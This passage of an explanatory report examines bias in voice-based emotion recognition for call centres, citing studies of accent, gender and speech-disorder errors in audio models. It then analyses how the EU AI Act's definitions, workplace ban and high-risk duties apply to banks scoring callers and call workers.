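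The finding applies fairly directly to transcript-only systems, which also work from text, although tweets aren't phone calls, people may swear less at a bank, and three annotators can't represent a whole community. The finding also illustrates how prejudiced labels arise, since someone who doesn't know the dialect may take banter for an insult. Dorn and colleagues cite research in which white people often read ambiguous expressions on Black people's faces as anger. Annotators might make the same mistake with voices, but studies of faces can't show how often.

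The closest thing to direct evidence comes from *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* (2023), which examined the large networks on which developers build emotion classifiers. The paper measured whether such a network places one group's voices closer to pleasant-sounding speech than another's. In 66 of 96 tests, the bias carried over into the emotional valence predicted by a classifier built on the network. Lin and colleagues, however, found that bias in these networks had little effect on gender gaps in accuracy. Both findings can be true, because a classifier could rate one group's voices as slightly less pleasant without making many more errors about them.

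There is little evidence on age beyond findings that transcription errors are more common for children and older people. Voices also tend to get harsher and breathier with age, and emotion software uses both qualities as cues.

### Voices changed by illness or disability

The strongest evidence of unequal errors concerns people with speech disorders. Narain and colleagues at Apple used 11,184 recordings of 434 people, most of whom had Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy or ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. In many recordings, people read sentences aloud or gave commands to a digital assistant, and the team found these overwhelmingly neutral in emotion. The table shows how often two systems labelled them "sad": Odyssey, a classifier trained on podcasts, and an audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

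| Speakers and task | Odyssey | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speech, sentences | 4% | 1% |
| Speech disorder, easier to understand, sentences | 74% | 3% |
| Speech disorder, harder to understand, sentences | 82% | 17% |
| Typical speech, commands | 4% | 1% |
| Speech disorder, easier to understand, commands | 49% | 5% |
| Speech disorder, harder to understand, commands | 69% | 23% |

The recordings of typical speech came from other datasets, so differences in microphones or clip length may explain part of the jump from 4% to 74%. Comparing people with speech disorders with each other avoids that problem. Among them, Odyssey labelled 76% of commands "sad" when the speaker's pitch was notably monotonous and 48% when it was less so. GPT-4o did much better, but it still labelled as neutral only about half of the sentences they read, compared with 91% for typical speakers.

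A depressed person may speak slowly and with little variation in pitch, and a stroke can slur speech or flatten its intonation. Autistic people's intonation often differs from what non-autistic listeners expect. In each case, the software could misclassify a lasting feature of the voice as a reaction to the call. Even when "sad" fits a depressed caller's mood, the bank would be wrong to conclude that its service upset her.

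Nobody appears to have published false-alarm rates from real helplines for callers who are autistic, have depression or have had a stroke. Edward Kang argues in an interview with NYU Steinhardt that emotion recognition excludes autistic people because they may express emotions in ways the systems don't handle. The Apple results make his argument plausible, but it is not a measurement.

Transcript-only systems also have difficulty with these callers, because speech recognisers often get many of their words wrong. The error rate is often more than 30% for people with moderate dysarthria (unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles) and more than 60% in severe cases, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025).

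### The same sentence in 43 voices

Different people usually say different things, so it is hard to know whether software is responding to the voice or the words. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton University study, avoided this problem by having 20 male and 23 female synthetic voices from Google say "I consider myself a great construction worker", then asking GPT-4o whether to promote each speaker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. When the sentence was about being a great makeup salesperson instead, the figures were 45% and 26%, so GPT-4o wasn't simply matching each gender to a stereotypical job.

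These percentages come from small samples. For the construction job, GPT-4o promoted 13 of 20 men and 8 of 23 women. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 7% of the time. The gap for the makeup job could easily be due to chance.

Other models did not show this pattern. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash promoted 50% of the male construction workers and 47.8% of the female ones, and it slightly favoured women for the makeup job. Qwen2-Audio, an open model, favoured women for both jobs, promoting 65.2% of the women and 45% of the men in construction.

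GPT-4o was less biased in some variants of the experiment, which He and colleagues describe in an earlier version of the paper. In one, all 43 voices said "I am a talented and skilled person", and GPT-4o had to recommend a career as a carpenter or a housekeeper. It chose carpenter for 75% of men and 70% of women. In another, it judged whether a student giving a presentation sounded confident, and it answered "Confident" for every voice.

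The confidence test is the closest of these to call analytics, since the model has to judge how someone sounds. But a model that gives everyone the same answer can't show a gap, so the result is weak evidence of fairness. In another variant, the researchers told GPT-4o to offer men a higher salary than women, and its offers matched the speaker's gender for 42 of the 43 voices. This shows that it could tell male from female voices, but not that it would discriminate without being told to.

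The experiment shows that a voice can change a model's decision even when the words are identical. It doesn't reliably estimate how often this happens or whom it favours, and none of these tasks involved naming an emotion.

Newer models' accuracy also varies with the speaker's voice. Shamsaie and Modarressi played synthetic speech to OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, using the same texts in 24 voices that differed in gender, age and accent. The OpenAI model correctly answered 93.8% of questions about what the speaker had said when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent. The Google model scored 94.6% and 89.8%. Both models were also better at recognising the style of delivery, such as cheerful or angry, in female voices, with gpt-realtime-2 scoring 71.4% for female voices and 65.2% for male ones. A single Google program generated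 all the voices, so this gap may exist because the program produced clearer emotions in its female voices.

*VIBE* (2026) instead used recordings of real people and measured how much the answers of eight audio models shifted with the speaker's accent on five open-ended tasks. On one task, seven of the models scored between 3.0 and 7.5, where lower means less bias, and the eighth, DeSTA, scored 27.4. The amount of accent bias may therefore depend heavily on which model a company chooses.

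A gap like the one in the promotion test could arise because the model processes some voices less accurately, or because it applies a stereotype to voices it processes well. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) proposes distinguishing these causes by comparing speech with text, sometimes with the speaker's demographic group stated. If a model responds to the written statement "the speaker is a woman" the same way it responds to a female voice, better audio processing won't help.

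### When the caller is the one who is prejudiced

Suppose two call-center workers at a bank are equally good at their jobs, and one has an Indian accent. Some customers become curt when they hear it, ask her to repeat things she said clearly, or demand to speak to someone else. The software correctly marks these customers as angry. The bank then averages customer sentiment for each worker, and her average is worse.

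The detector from the earlier examples catches 80% of angry calls and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 15% of a woman's callers are angry and 10% of her male colleague's are, it would flag 20.5% of her calls and 17% of his. Her own score may also drop if she sounds tense after being insulted.

A more accurate detector would make this worse by widening the difference between their scores. Transcript-only systems have the same problem because much of the hostility is in the words. The bank could reduce the problem by leaving customers' sentiment out of workers' evaluations, or by having a manager listen to the calls before counting them.

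Nobody appears to have measured how large this effect is. Pannini and Benassi interviewed union representatives in UK call centres, many of whom suspected that sentiment analysis is sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodiverse staff. Managers and software suppliers typically told workers that only the technical content of a conversation counted. Even if that were true, a customer's prejudice could still affect the score through what the customer says.

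### What the remedies leave unsolved

The most obvious remedy is balanced training data. The correlations that Lin and colleagues found suggest it would help with gender, as long as developers balance the emotions within each gender and not just the number of men and women. If recordings of some groups are scarce, developers can create more. *CO-VADA* (2025) does this with voice conversion, which keeps the emotion in a clip but replaces the speaker's voice with someone else's.

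Extra data doesn't correct prejudiced labels. If annotators hear calm Black speakers as angry, training the software on more clips they labeled will reinforce the mistake. Narain and colleagues avoided relying on listeners' reactions by having GPT-4o rate transcripts of people with speech disorders, then training an audio model on those ratings. This improved the model's results for those speakers without worsening them for others. But a model can't learn what an unusual tone of voice means from ratings based on words, and those ratings would carry over any bias GPT-4o has against dialects.

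Another remedy is to compare each caller with their own usual voice, so that a man with Parkinson's disease would not seem sad merely because his pitch is always flat. Research on transcription supports the general idea. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, cut the error rate for speakers with dysarthria from 71% to 32% by combining what a model learned from other dysarthric speakers with recordings of the individual.

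A bank may not have earlier recordings of a caller, though, and keeping a profile of her voice raises privacy problems. If the bank instead uses the first minute of the call as a baseline, a caller who is furious from the start will seem normal.

The bank could also set a different threshold for each group. In the two-accent example, it could raise the anger score needed to flag callers with accent B until their false-alarm rate fell to 8%. The detector would then probably miss more angry callers with that accent. The bank would also have to find out or guess each caller's accent, and two people who sounded equally angry could get different labels. *Only Subsets Matters*, a paper on emotion recognition, describes earlier work suggesting that fairness between groups and fairness between individuals may be incompatible.

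Equal error rates don't make flags equally trustworthy either. Suppose the detector now catches 80% of angry callers and wrongly flags 8% of calm ones for both accents. If 5% of callers with accent A are angry and 20% of those with accent B are, perhaps because a branch closed in their area, a flag is right 34% of the time for accent A and 71% for accent B. Shamsaie and Modarressi cite proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova that when groups' base rates differ, no imperfect scoring system can have equal error rates across the groups and also give a score the same meaning in each.

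Developers can penalise a model during training for treating groups differently, but this may narrow the gap between groups by making the model perform worse overall. When Pang and colleagues raised a fixed penalty from 0 to 10, the average gender gap fell from 5.0 to 2.5 points, and the overall F1 score fell from 47.5% to 29.7%. Adjusting the penalty as training progressed avoided the drop in F1, but the gap fell only to 4.3 points.

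The last option is to remove the vocal traits that reveal who is speaking, which a transcript does most thoroughly. All 43 voices in the Princeton experiment would have produced the same text, so, as He and colleagues point out, differences between the voices couldn't have affected the result. But a transcript still shows dialect, transcription errors are more common for some speakers than others, and the software can no longer use the shake in a caller's voice.

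Shamsaie and Modarressi try to keep the sound while separating the useful information from the speaker's identity. In the numbers that a speech network produces for each clip, some patterns carry the meaning of the words and others carry the speaker's age, gender and accent. Where these patterns overlap, a classifier that uses the meaning also picks up some of the identity. For simple classifiers, and under a simplified model of the network, they prove that

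*D*² ≥ *ρ*²*δ*²Λ / *m*

Here *D*² is the average squared gap between two groups' outputs, *ρ*² is the share of the classifier that relies on meaning, *δ* is how far apart the groups' voices are, *m* is the number of dimensions, and Λ is the overlap, from 0 to 1. The more overlap there is, the larger the gap must be on average. In the ten networks tested, overlap and measured gaps had a correlation of 0.93.

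They then trained an add-on to reduce the overlap, and it cut the gender gap in emotion recall from 4.4 to 1.8 points on CREMA-D, a dataset of recordings of real actors. The method needs access to the network's internal numbers, which a bank that rents a commercial model won't have. It also can't fully separate feeling from identity, because pitch is a cue to both.

None of these remedies changes what happens to callers after the detector flags them. In the two-accent example, it wrongly flags 76 more callers with accent B than with accent A. If the bank holds refunds for flagged callers, those extra 76 people wait for their money. The bank could prevent that delay by no longer holding refunds because of a flag, without waiting for better software.

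## What counts as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition apply to the bank's software only if it meets the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. If it does, the bank generally can't use it on call workers and takes on extra duties when using it on callers. Software that outputs "angry, 0.82" could still fall outside the definition.

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as software "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data (European Commission, *Article 3*). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition (consolidated text in Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

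Most of the detail on the definition comes from Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, and from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover the same definition and add an example about call-centre customers. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) add nothing to the definition and refer readers to the examples in the high-risk guidelines, which were still a draft at the time.

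### Purpose, emotions and intentions

The European Commission counts software as emotion recognition whether it identifies an emotion or infers one. Software identifies an emotion when it matches a voice to a pattern programmed in beforehand, and infers one when it works out the answer by other means, such as machine learning. Most of the classifiers described earlier infer emotions.

The words "for the purpose of" refer to a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, writes in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. A voice analyser that does no better than chance can therefore still be an emotion recognition system if its provider sells it as a way to tell who is afraid. A provider that promises on its website to show how customers feel will also have trouble arguing that its product only measures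 pitch.

Recital 18 gives eleven examples of emotions or intentions, including happiness, anger, contempt, satisfaction and amusement, but all eleven are emotions. In *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, Santalu, a data protection lawyer, notes that an intention concerns the future, while everything on the list is a reaction to the present. Santalu also reports that legislators dropped "thoughts" and "states of mind" from earlier drafts of the definition.

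The European Commission says that "emotions" and "intentions" should be read broadly, and that a vendor can't avoid the definition by calling its output an "attitude". Its 2026 draft applies the same reasoning to police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" to predict a fight. The draft treats that flag as an inference of anger, regardless of its label.

The definition may cover the voice "risk" scores that insurers use on claims. Clearspeed says its product doesn't understand intent, but insurers treat a high score as a reason to investigate, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines mention lie detectors among the uses of emotion recognition. A court could well decide that such a score infers an intention from the voice, though neither set of guidelines deals with this case.

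Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that detects tiredness in a driver's voice to prevent accidents falls outside the definition. It also excludes the "mere detection" of readily apparent expressions, such as a smile, a whisper or a raised voice, unless they are used to identify or infer emotions. This distinction fits the evidence from acted speech fairly well, since a loud voice alone doesn't show that the speaker is angry.

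### Biometric data that identifies nobody

Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". The Act gives facial images and fingerprints as examples, and the guidelines add the voice. The average pitch and jitter that software calculates from the bank caller's clip would therefore count as biometric data.

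The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, counts data as biometric only if they "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. The AI Act leaves out this condition because emotion software doesn't need to identify the speaker. Thousands of people could share the same average pitch and loudness over seven seconds. Santalu points out that most emotion recognition would fall outside the Act if the data had to identify the speaker. The European Commission gives a similar reason in its 2026 draft, and adds in the call-centre example that it doesn't matter whether the system is meant to identify the customer.

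The caller must be identifiable in some way, because the definition begins with "personal data", but the software doesn't have to be able to identify her by her voice. The bank's callers are identifiable because each call is linked to an account.

One argument for the stricter reading is that Recital 14 calls for interpreting the Act's "biometric data" in the light of the GDPR's definition. The Dutch data protection authority took this view in 2024, according to DataGuidance. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, complains in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the Commission seems to have disregarded the recital.

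But if identification were necessary, a vendor could argue that its pitch averages identify nobody, and the rules on emotion recognition would apply to very little. A recital can help interpret an ambiguous word, but it's a poor basis for restoring a condition that the legislators omitted. *EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann et al., 2023) discusses a separate term, "biometric-based data", which was used while the Act was being drafted. The final Act has only one term, without the identification condition.

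### The limit missing from the ban

Article 5(1)(f), which protects call workers, prohibits "AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't use the defined term "emotion recognition system" or mention biometric data. Read literally, it would prohibit a bank from using AI to score its call workers' transcripts for irritation.

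The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, although the ban's text does not state this limit. In paragraph 245 of the guidelines, the Commission says that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition "for consistency reasons".

Santalu reached the same conclusion before the guidelines came out. The Act switches between "infer", "detect" and "emotional state" without any obvious pattern, which looks more like careless drafting than a deliberate choice. Recital 44, which explains the ban, also refers to systems that use biometric data. The Dutch authority had already described the ban this way in October 2024, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's response to the authority's consultation (EPIC, 2024).

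The literal reading would also produce odd results. The same transcript tool would be illegal to use on call workers but wouldn't count as high-risk emotion recognition when used on callers. A writing assistant that warned an employee that her email sounded angry might be illegal too.

On the other hand, the legislators had a defined term available and chose different words. The next item in the list, Article 5(1)(g), bans sorting people by characteristics such as race or political opinion, and it expressly requires that the sorting use biometric data. The legislators could have written the same limit into Article 5(1)(f).

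The Commission's appeal to consistency also widens the ban to cover "intentions", which the article doesn't mention either. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the text leaves intentions out, which would matter to an employer that wanted to use workers' voices to predict who was about to resign. In *Teaching without emotions*, Kupiec argues for including intentions as a protective interpretation, but wrongly says the article "explicitly" covers them.

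The Commission is probably right that the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, mainly because Recital 44 supports that reading. But a company that scores call workers' emotions from transcripts is relying on non-binding guidance that conflicts with the literal wording of the ban.

### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to common call-analytics outputs. "Guidelines" means the Commission's 2025 document unless otherwise noted, and "interpretation" marks a question that neither set of guidelines addresses directly.

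| Output | Emotion recognition? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment from a transcript alone | Probably not | Interpretation, by analogy with written text |
| Sentiment from transcript and tone combined | Yes | Interpretation |
| "Raised voice" | No | Recital 18 and guidelines |
| Anger inferred from a raised voice | Yes | Recital 18 and guidelines |
| "Angry attitude" inferred from the voice | Yes | Guidelines |
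| Customer satisfaction from tone, pitch and volume | Yes | 2026 draft guidelines |
| Fatigue or pain | No | Recital 18 and guidelines |
| Stress inferred from the voice | Probably | Interpretation, with indirect support in the guidelines |
| Counts of talk-over and silence | No, unless they feed an emotion score | Interpretation |
| Likelihood of cancelling, predicted from the voice | Probably | Interpretation |
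| Summary from an end-to-end audio model | Probably not | Interpretation |

The later documents don't reverse any answer from 2025, but the draft makes explicit that a company that uses customers' voices to estimate satisfaction is using emotion recognition. This applies even if the company only wants statistics or a signal for when to pass an angry caller to a person.

Call transcripts are less clearly exempt than vendors suggest. The European Commission's exemption concerns software that infers emotions from written text to judge the style or tone of an article. The Commission's 2026 draft changes this to "typed text", but a caller's words are spoken. A speech recogniser also has to process the caller's voice to produce the transcript, which seems close to "specific technical processing". A plain transcript is probably still exempt, because it records what the caller said and not how her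 voice sounded. That argument is weaker if the software adds notes such as "shouting" or "sighs".

A voice system that also analyses text can still count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition doesn't require the inference to come from biometric data alone. For example, a product that weights tone at 25% and words at 75% still infers emotion partly from the voice.

Suppose the bank's screen shows only "raised voice", and the call worker concludes that the caller is angry. Santalu asks whether a human inference like this could make the detector an emotion recognition system, and the Act doesn't clearly answer. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's law blog, warns that vendors could use the exception for apparent expressions as a loophole. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists a raised voice among the proxies for emotion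 in its summary of the draft. One sensible test is what the alert triggers. If it opens a script for calming angry customers, the designers have already inferred anger from the raised voice.

The Act doesn't say whether stress is an emotion or a physical state. Respondents to the Dutch consultation found this unclear, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*. The 2025 guidelines indirectly suggest that stress is an emotion, according to the Wolters Kluwer post, because the Commission says there that general monitoring of workers' stress doesn't qualify for the medical or safety exception. If stress were a physical state like fatigue, the ban wouldn't apply and nobody would need the exception. This isn't conclusive, because the Commission treats burnout and depression the same way, and those aren't obviously emotions either.

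**Talk-over and silence.** Counts of interruptions alone fall outside the definition because they involve no inference about feelings. A "frustration" score built from those counts may fall within it, because the guidelines' description of behavioural biometrics includes the timing of bodily behaviour, with the voice as one example. A vendor therefore can't safely assume that a score is exempt because it ignores pitch. Vendors have a reason to build such scores, because turn-taking was a better guide to satisfaction than the sound of the voice in the Latin American telecoms study.

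A prediction that a caller will cancel falls outside the definition if it is based only on account history, because it uses no biometric data. If it uses the caller's voice, it is arguably covered, since "about to leave" naturally describes an intention and the Commission wants a broad reading. The vendor could argue, with some force, that the prediction forecasts an event and makes no claim about the caller's state of mind, since she may not have decided anything yet.

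### An audio model that only writes summaries

An end-to-end audio model is the hardest case. Suppose the bank asks one to summarise the call, and the summary begins, "The customer, clearly upset, disputed a £312 charge." The model may have based "upset" on her words or on the shake in her voice, and the bank has no easy way to tell which.

The definition focuses on purpose, which helps the bank's case because the bank asked a general-purpose system for a summary. The European Commission treats AI companions similarly in the 2026 draft, where it says some might count as emotion recognition if their intended use includes inferring emotions from voice or video calls.

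But a footnote in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggests that, when a company places a product on the market, it may be enough for the ban to apply that the technology "is capable of inferring emotions". Taken literally, this could prohibit the sale of almost any good audio model to employers, which the Commission can hardly have intended. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that can also report moods.

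*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Recital 12 explains that the ban covers both systems built for this purpose and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. EU legislators added no similar rule about unintended outputs for emotion recognition. This suggests that an occasional "clearly upset" in a summary isn't enough to make a system count as emotion recognition, although a ban written two years later for a different harm is weak evidence of what the original text means.

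The bank could reduce the risk by telling the model to report only feelings that the caller put into words, and by checking a sample of summaries. It could also send the model a transcript instead of the audio. If the bank asks the model how the caller sounds or feels, it is probably using the model for emotion recognition, even if the provider sold the model for another purpose.

### Does exempting text make sense?

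The exemption for text is fairly easy to apply, but it doesn't match the EU's reasons for restricting emotion recognition. Recital 44 cites limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, and inferring emotion from text has the same problems. In the Dutch-language customer chats, outsiders' labels matched the writers' own poorly, and one popular text model wrongly detected anger far more often in African American English than in General American English.

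Text can also reveal more than the voice. In the Latin American study, the words predicted customers' own satisfaction ratings much better than the voice and turn-taking did. If the concern is companies learning too much about people's feelings, text analysis is the more intrusive method, even though it is exempt.

Under the European Commission's 2026 draft, inferring emotions from how someone presses the keys uses biometric data, but inferring them through stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, doesn't. This makes the boundary look even stranger, because writing style is arguably a behavioural characteristic too, and researchers use it to identify anonymous authors.

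The best argument for the exemption is that people choose their words but only partly control their voices. The bank caller can choose not to say she is frightened, but her voice may still shake. Her voice also carries clues to her age, sex and health that a transcript mostly leaves out. A score based on text is also easier for her to dispute, because someone can reread the sentences behind it, whereas there is little to discuss about an average pitch.

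This is a good reason to regulate voice analysis more strictly, but a weaker reason for leaving text out of the workplace ban. Kupiec argues that the ban rests mainly on the imbalance of power between institutions and the people subject to them, and that more accurate software wouldn't remove the problem. He accepts that text falls outside the ban, but his argument applies equally to a call worker who loses part of her pay because software scored her transcript too low for warmth. Other rules on evaluating workers may still protect her. If legislators wanted the emotion rules to protect her too, they could keep the definition of biometric data and separately restrict the use of transcript-based emotion scores in pay decisions.

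## What the Act bans for call workers and allows for callers

The AI Act can prohibit a bank from inferring a call worker's emotions from their voice while allowing the same inference about a caller. If the bank's software infers from the caller's voice that she is angry, the Act requires the bank to tell her that it uses such software and, from December 2027, to meet a longer list of duties. If the software infers the same thing about the call worker, the bank risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The UK is outside the Act, so in the example from here on, the woman with the £312 charge has reached the bank's Dublin office.

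### The workplace ban, condition by condition

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a practice breaks Article 5(1)(f) only if it meets four conditions. First, someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service to infer emotions, or uses it. Second, the system infers emotions, which the Commission takes to mean inferring them from biometric data such as the voice. Third, this happens in a workplace or an educational institution. Fourth, the system does not serve a medical or safety purpose.

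The first condition covers selling as well as using, so a vendor and a bank can both break the law with the same dashboard. A call worker's consent doesn't make the dashboard legal, because the article makes no exception for consent. That seems right, since few workers can comfortably refuse a request from the company that decides their pay.

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include virtual spaces, so the ban applies to people who take calls from home. In its reading, the ban covers employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers, people on probation and job applicants. A bank therefore can't avoid the ban by outsourcing its calls to another company. A company in the EU would also be breaking the law if it screened applicants for contact-centre jobs by inferring emotions from their voices, much as iOCO describes doing in South Africa.

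According to the Commission's examples, a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, such as anger, but it may use voice recognition to track anger or impatience in its customers, for example to help employees cope with such customers.

Some callers, however, are at work when they call. The ban should protect a bank clerk who rings the bank's own HR helpline, because the company analysing her voice is her employer. A very literal reading would also protect an accountant who rings the bank about her firm's overdraft. But the bank has no power over the accountant's job, and the Commission's example, which allows call centres to track customers, doesn't distinguish between business and private customers, so the bank can probably treat her like any other customer.

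### Training, medical use and safety

The Commission allows a call centre to use emotion recognition to train a worker if nobody responsible for HR gets the results and they can't affect her assessment or promotion. It presumably reasons that an employer gains no power from results it never sees. But Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and a court might not accept a third.

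Coaching software that alerts supervisors wouldn't qualify if the alerts reflected the worker's tone of voice. Software that shows its prompts only to the worker comes closer to qualifying. The Commission adds that the system must not affect the work relationship at all. That is an odd condition for training, since a worker who learns something will probably get better appraisals. A more sensible reading is that the employer may reward better work but may not use the scores.

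The medical exception covers therapeutic use of devices that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The Commission also cites software that helps employees with autism, for instance to understand their colleagues' emotions. An employer can't use the exception to measure job satisfaction, motivation or general well-being, even with good intentions.

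"Safety" means protecting life and health. The Commission expressly excludes protecting property from theft or fraud, so a bank can't scan its call workers' voices for signs that one of them is selling card details. An employer may monitor stress or lapses of concentration in people who handle dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the data to judge their performance. The employer must also show that the monitoring is strictly necessary, limit how long it lasts and whom it covers, and check that nothing less intrusive would work.

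The European Commission says the workplace ban doesn't cover voice monitors that analyse emergency calls, because they aren't aimed at the staff. They may still be high-risk, which means they are legal but subject to extra duties. Software that sorts calls to 112, the EU's emergency number, by urgency is high-risk under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but software that only transcribes what a panicking caller says isn't.

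Monitoring the emergency call-takers themselves is harder to justify, because the safety exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring. An ambulance service could argue with some force that a dispatcher who loses concentration endangers lives, like a crane driver who does. But it would still have to explain why shorter shifts or a second person on the desk wouldn't solve the problem.

### One engine on both channels

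Many call analytics products, such as Amazon's Contact Lens, score both people on the line. If the bank buys a product that infers emotions from the voice, it has to stop the software from inferring its call workers' emotions, even if it only wanted to learn about customers.

When each speaker has a separate channel, the bank can transcribe both channels but send only the caller's to the emotion model. Hiding the worker's score on the dashboard isn't enough, because the software would still infer the worker's emotions.

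A single mixed track makes this harder because the program that separates the speakers makes mistakes. Suppose the worker talks for five minutes per call, or about 40 clips, and the program attributes 5% of those clips to the caller. The emotion model then labels two clips of the worker's voice per call, or 80 a day for someone who takes 40 calls.

The European Commission discusses a similar problem with systems meant to detect aggression at football stadiums or railway stations, which inevitably monitor the security staff too. It considers these systems outside the ban because assessing employees isn't their main objective. The organisation using the system must still take steps to avoid screening employees, and must make sure that any who are screened aren't harmed as a result.

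The bank can probably rely on this passage for the stray clips, as long as it never links them to the worker's name. It would have more trouble defending a system that analysed a separate worker channel, because it could leave that channel out, whereas the operator of a stadium camera can't avoid filming the guards.

Suppose the bank scores only its callers but averages their anger scores for each call worker. The software infers nothing about the worker's emotions, so Article 5(1)(f) probably doesn't protect her, even if prejudiced callers worsen her average and cost her money.

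Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour (point 4(b)). According to the European Commission's 2026 draft, this covers evaluating the quality of someone's work and how they respond to clients, whether or not the results affect pay. Point 4(b) doesn't depend on biometric data, so a system that scores workers' transcripts for warmth may fall outside the ban and still be high-risk. The draft excludes from this category tools that support workers without pushing them to be more productive, as long as only the worker sees what the tool flags.

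### What "high-risk" means for a caller's score

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III. The bank may use it on callers, but both the bank and the system's provider have duties under the Act.

The provider of a high-risk system can sometimes exempt it, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision, but this is unlikely to help a vendor of emotion recognition. According to the European Commission, the exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as behaviour or reliability, from their personal data. A program that decides whether an identifiable customer is angry almost certainly does this.

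Having a person approve each decision doesn't change how the Act classifies a system, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A vendor also can't change the classification by splitting its product into one module that measures pitch and another that uses the measurements to label a voice "angry", because the Commission assesses modules that work together as one system.

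The provider has the heavier duties. It must manage the system's risks, document how the system works, check the quality of the training data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it has done all this. It must also give the system's accuracy in the instructions, with the metrics used to measure it.

That last duty could be anywhere from nearly useless to very useful to buyers, depending on which measure the vendor reports. A vendor with results like those in the Mandarin hospital test could choose to report either 61.5% or 87.2%.

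The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's duties as the deployer. The bank has to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight of the system to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A call worker who sees that the software has misjudged a caller but can't take her out of the retention queue wouldn't have the required authority. The bank also has to keep the system's logs, for at least six months in most cases. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

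If the software helps the bank make decisions about callers, such as whose refund to hold, the bank must tell them that it is using a high-risk system on them. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

The 2026 amendments also make it easier to look for bias. Under strict safeguards, providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extends this permission to companies that use the systems. A bank that wanted to know how often its software misreads callers with Parkinson's disease could now argue that it needs to record which callers have the disease, if it had no other way to find out.

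### Telling the caller

Article 50(3) requires anyone who uses emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires this information to be clear, accessible and given no later than their first exposure. For live analysis, the bank has to tell callers about the emotion recognition before the software starts scoring them.

The usual announcement that calls may be recorded for training purposes probably isn't enough, because it doesn't mention emotions or voice analysis. A better announcement would be "We use software that estimates how you feel from your voice." If the software also accidentally picks up clips of call workers, the bank should tell those workers too.

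The duty applies to recordings as well as live calls, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A bank that wants to run new software on old recordings may therefore have to contact people who called months ago and were told only that the call might be recorded.

According to the same page, the notice needn't explain what the system is for. A bank could tell a caller that software is analysing her emotions without saying whether the purpose is to find her a sympathetic specialist or to decide whether she is a fraud. Article 50(3) also gives her no right to refuse, so unless other law or the bank lets her opt out, she can only accept the analysis or hang up.

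A notice can also fail because callers don't take it in. Researchers interviewed claimants about the British trial of voice risk analysis, and most had not taken in the notice.

The notice requirement has an exception for systems "permitted by law to detect, prevent or investigate criminal offences", subject to safeguards. A bank might claim it for software that checks calls for fraud, since the wording doesn't mention the police and "permitted" sounds looser than "authorised by law", the phrase in Article 50(1). But if "permitted" only meant "not forbidden", the exception would cover any company that said it was looking for crime. A bank would be unwise to drop the notice without a specific legal basis for its fraud checks.

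### Exploiting what the caller feels

Two other bans protect callers from some uses of emotion recognition. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit someone's vulnerability because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system's purpose or effect is to distort people's behaviour and it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

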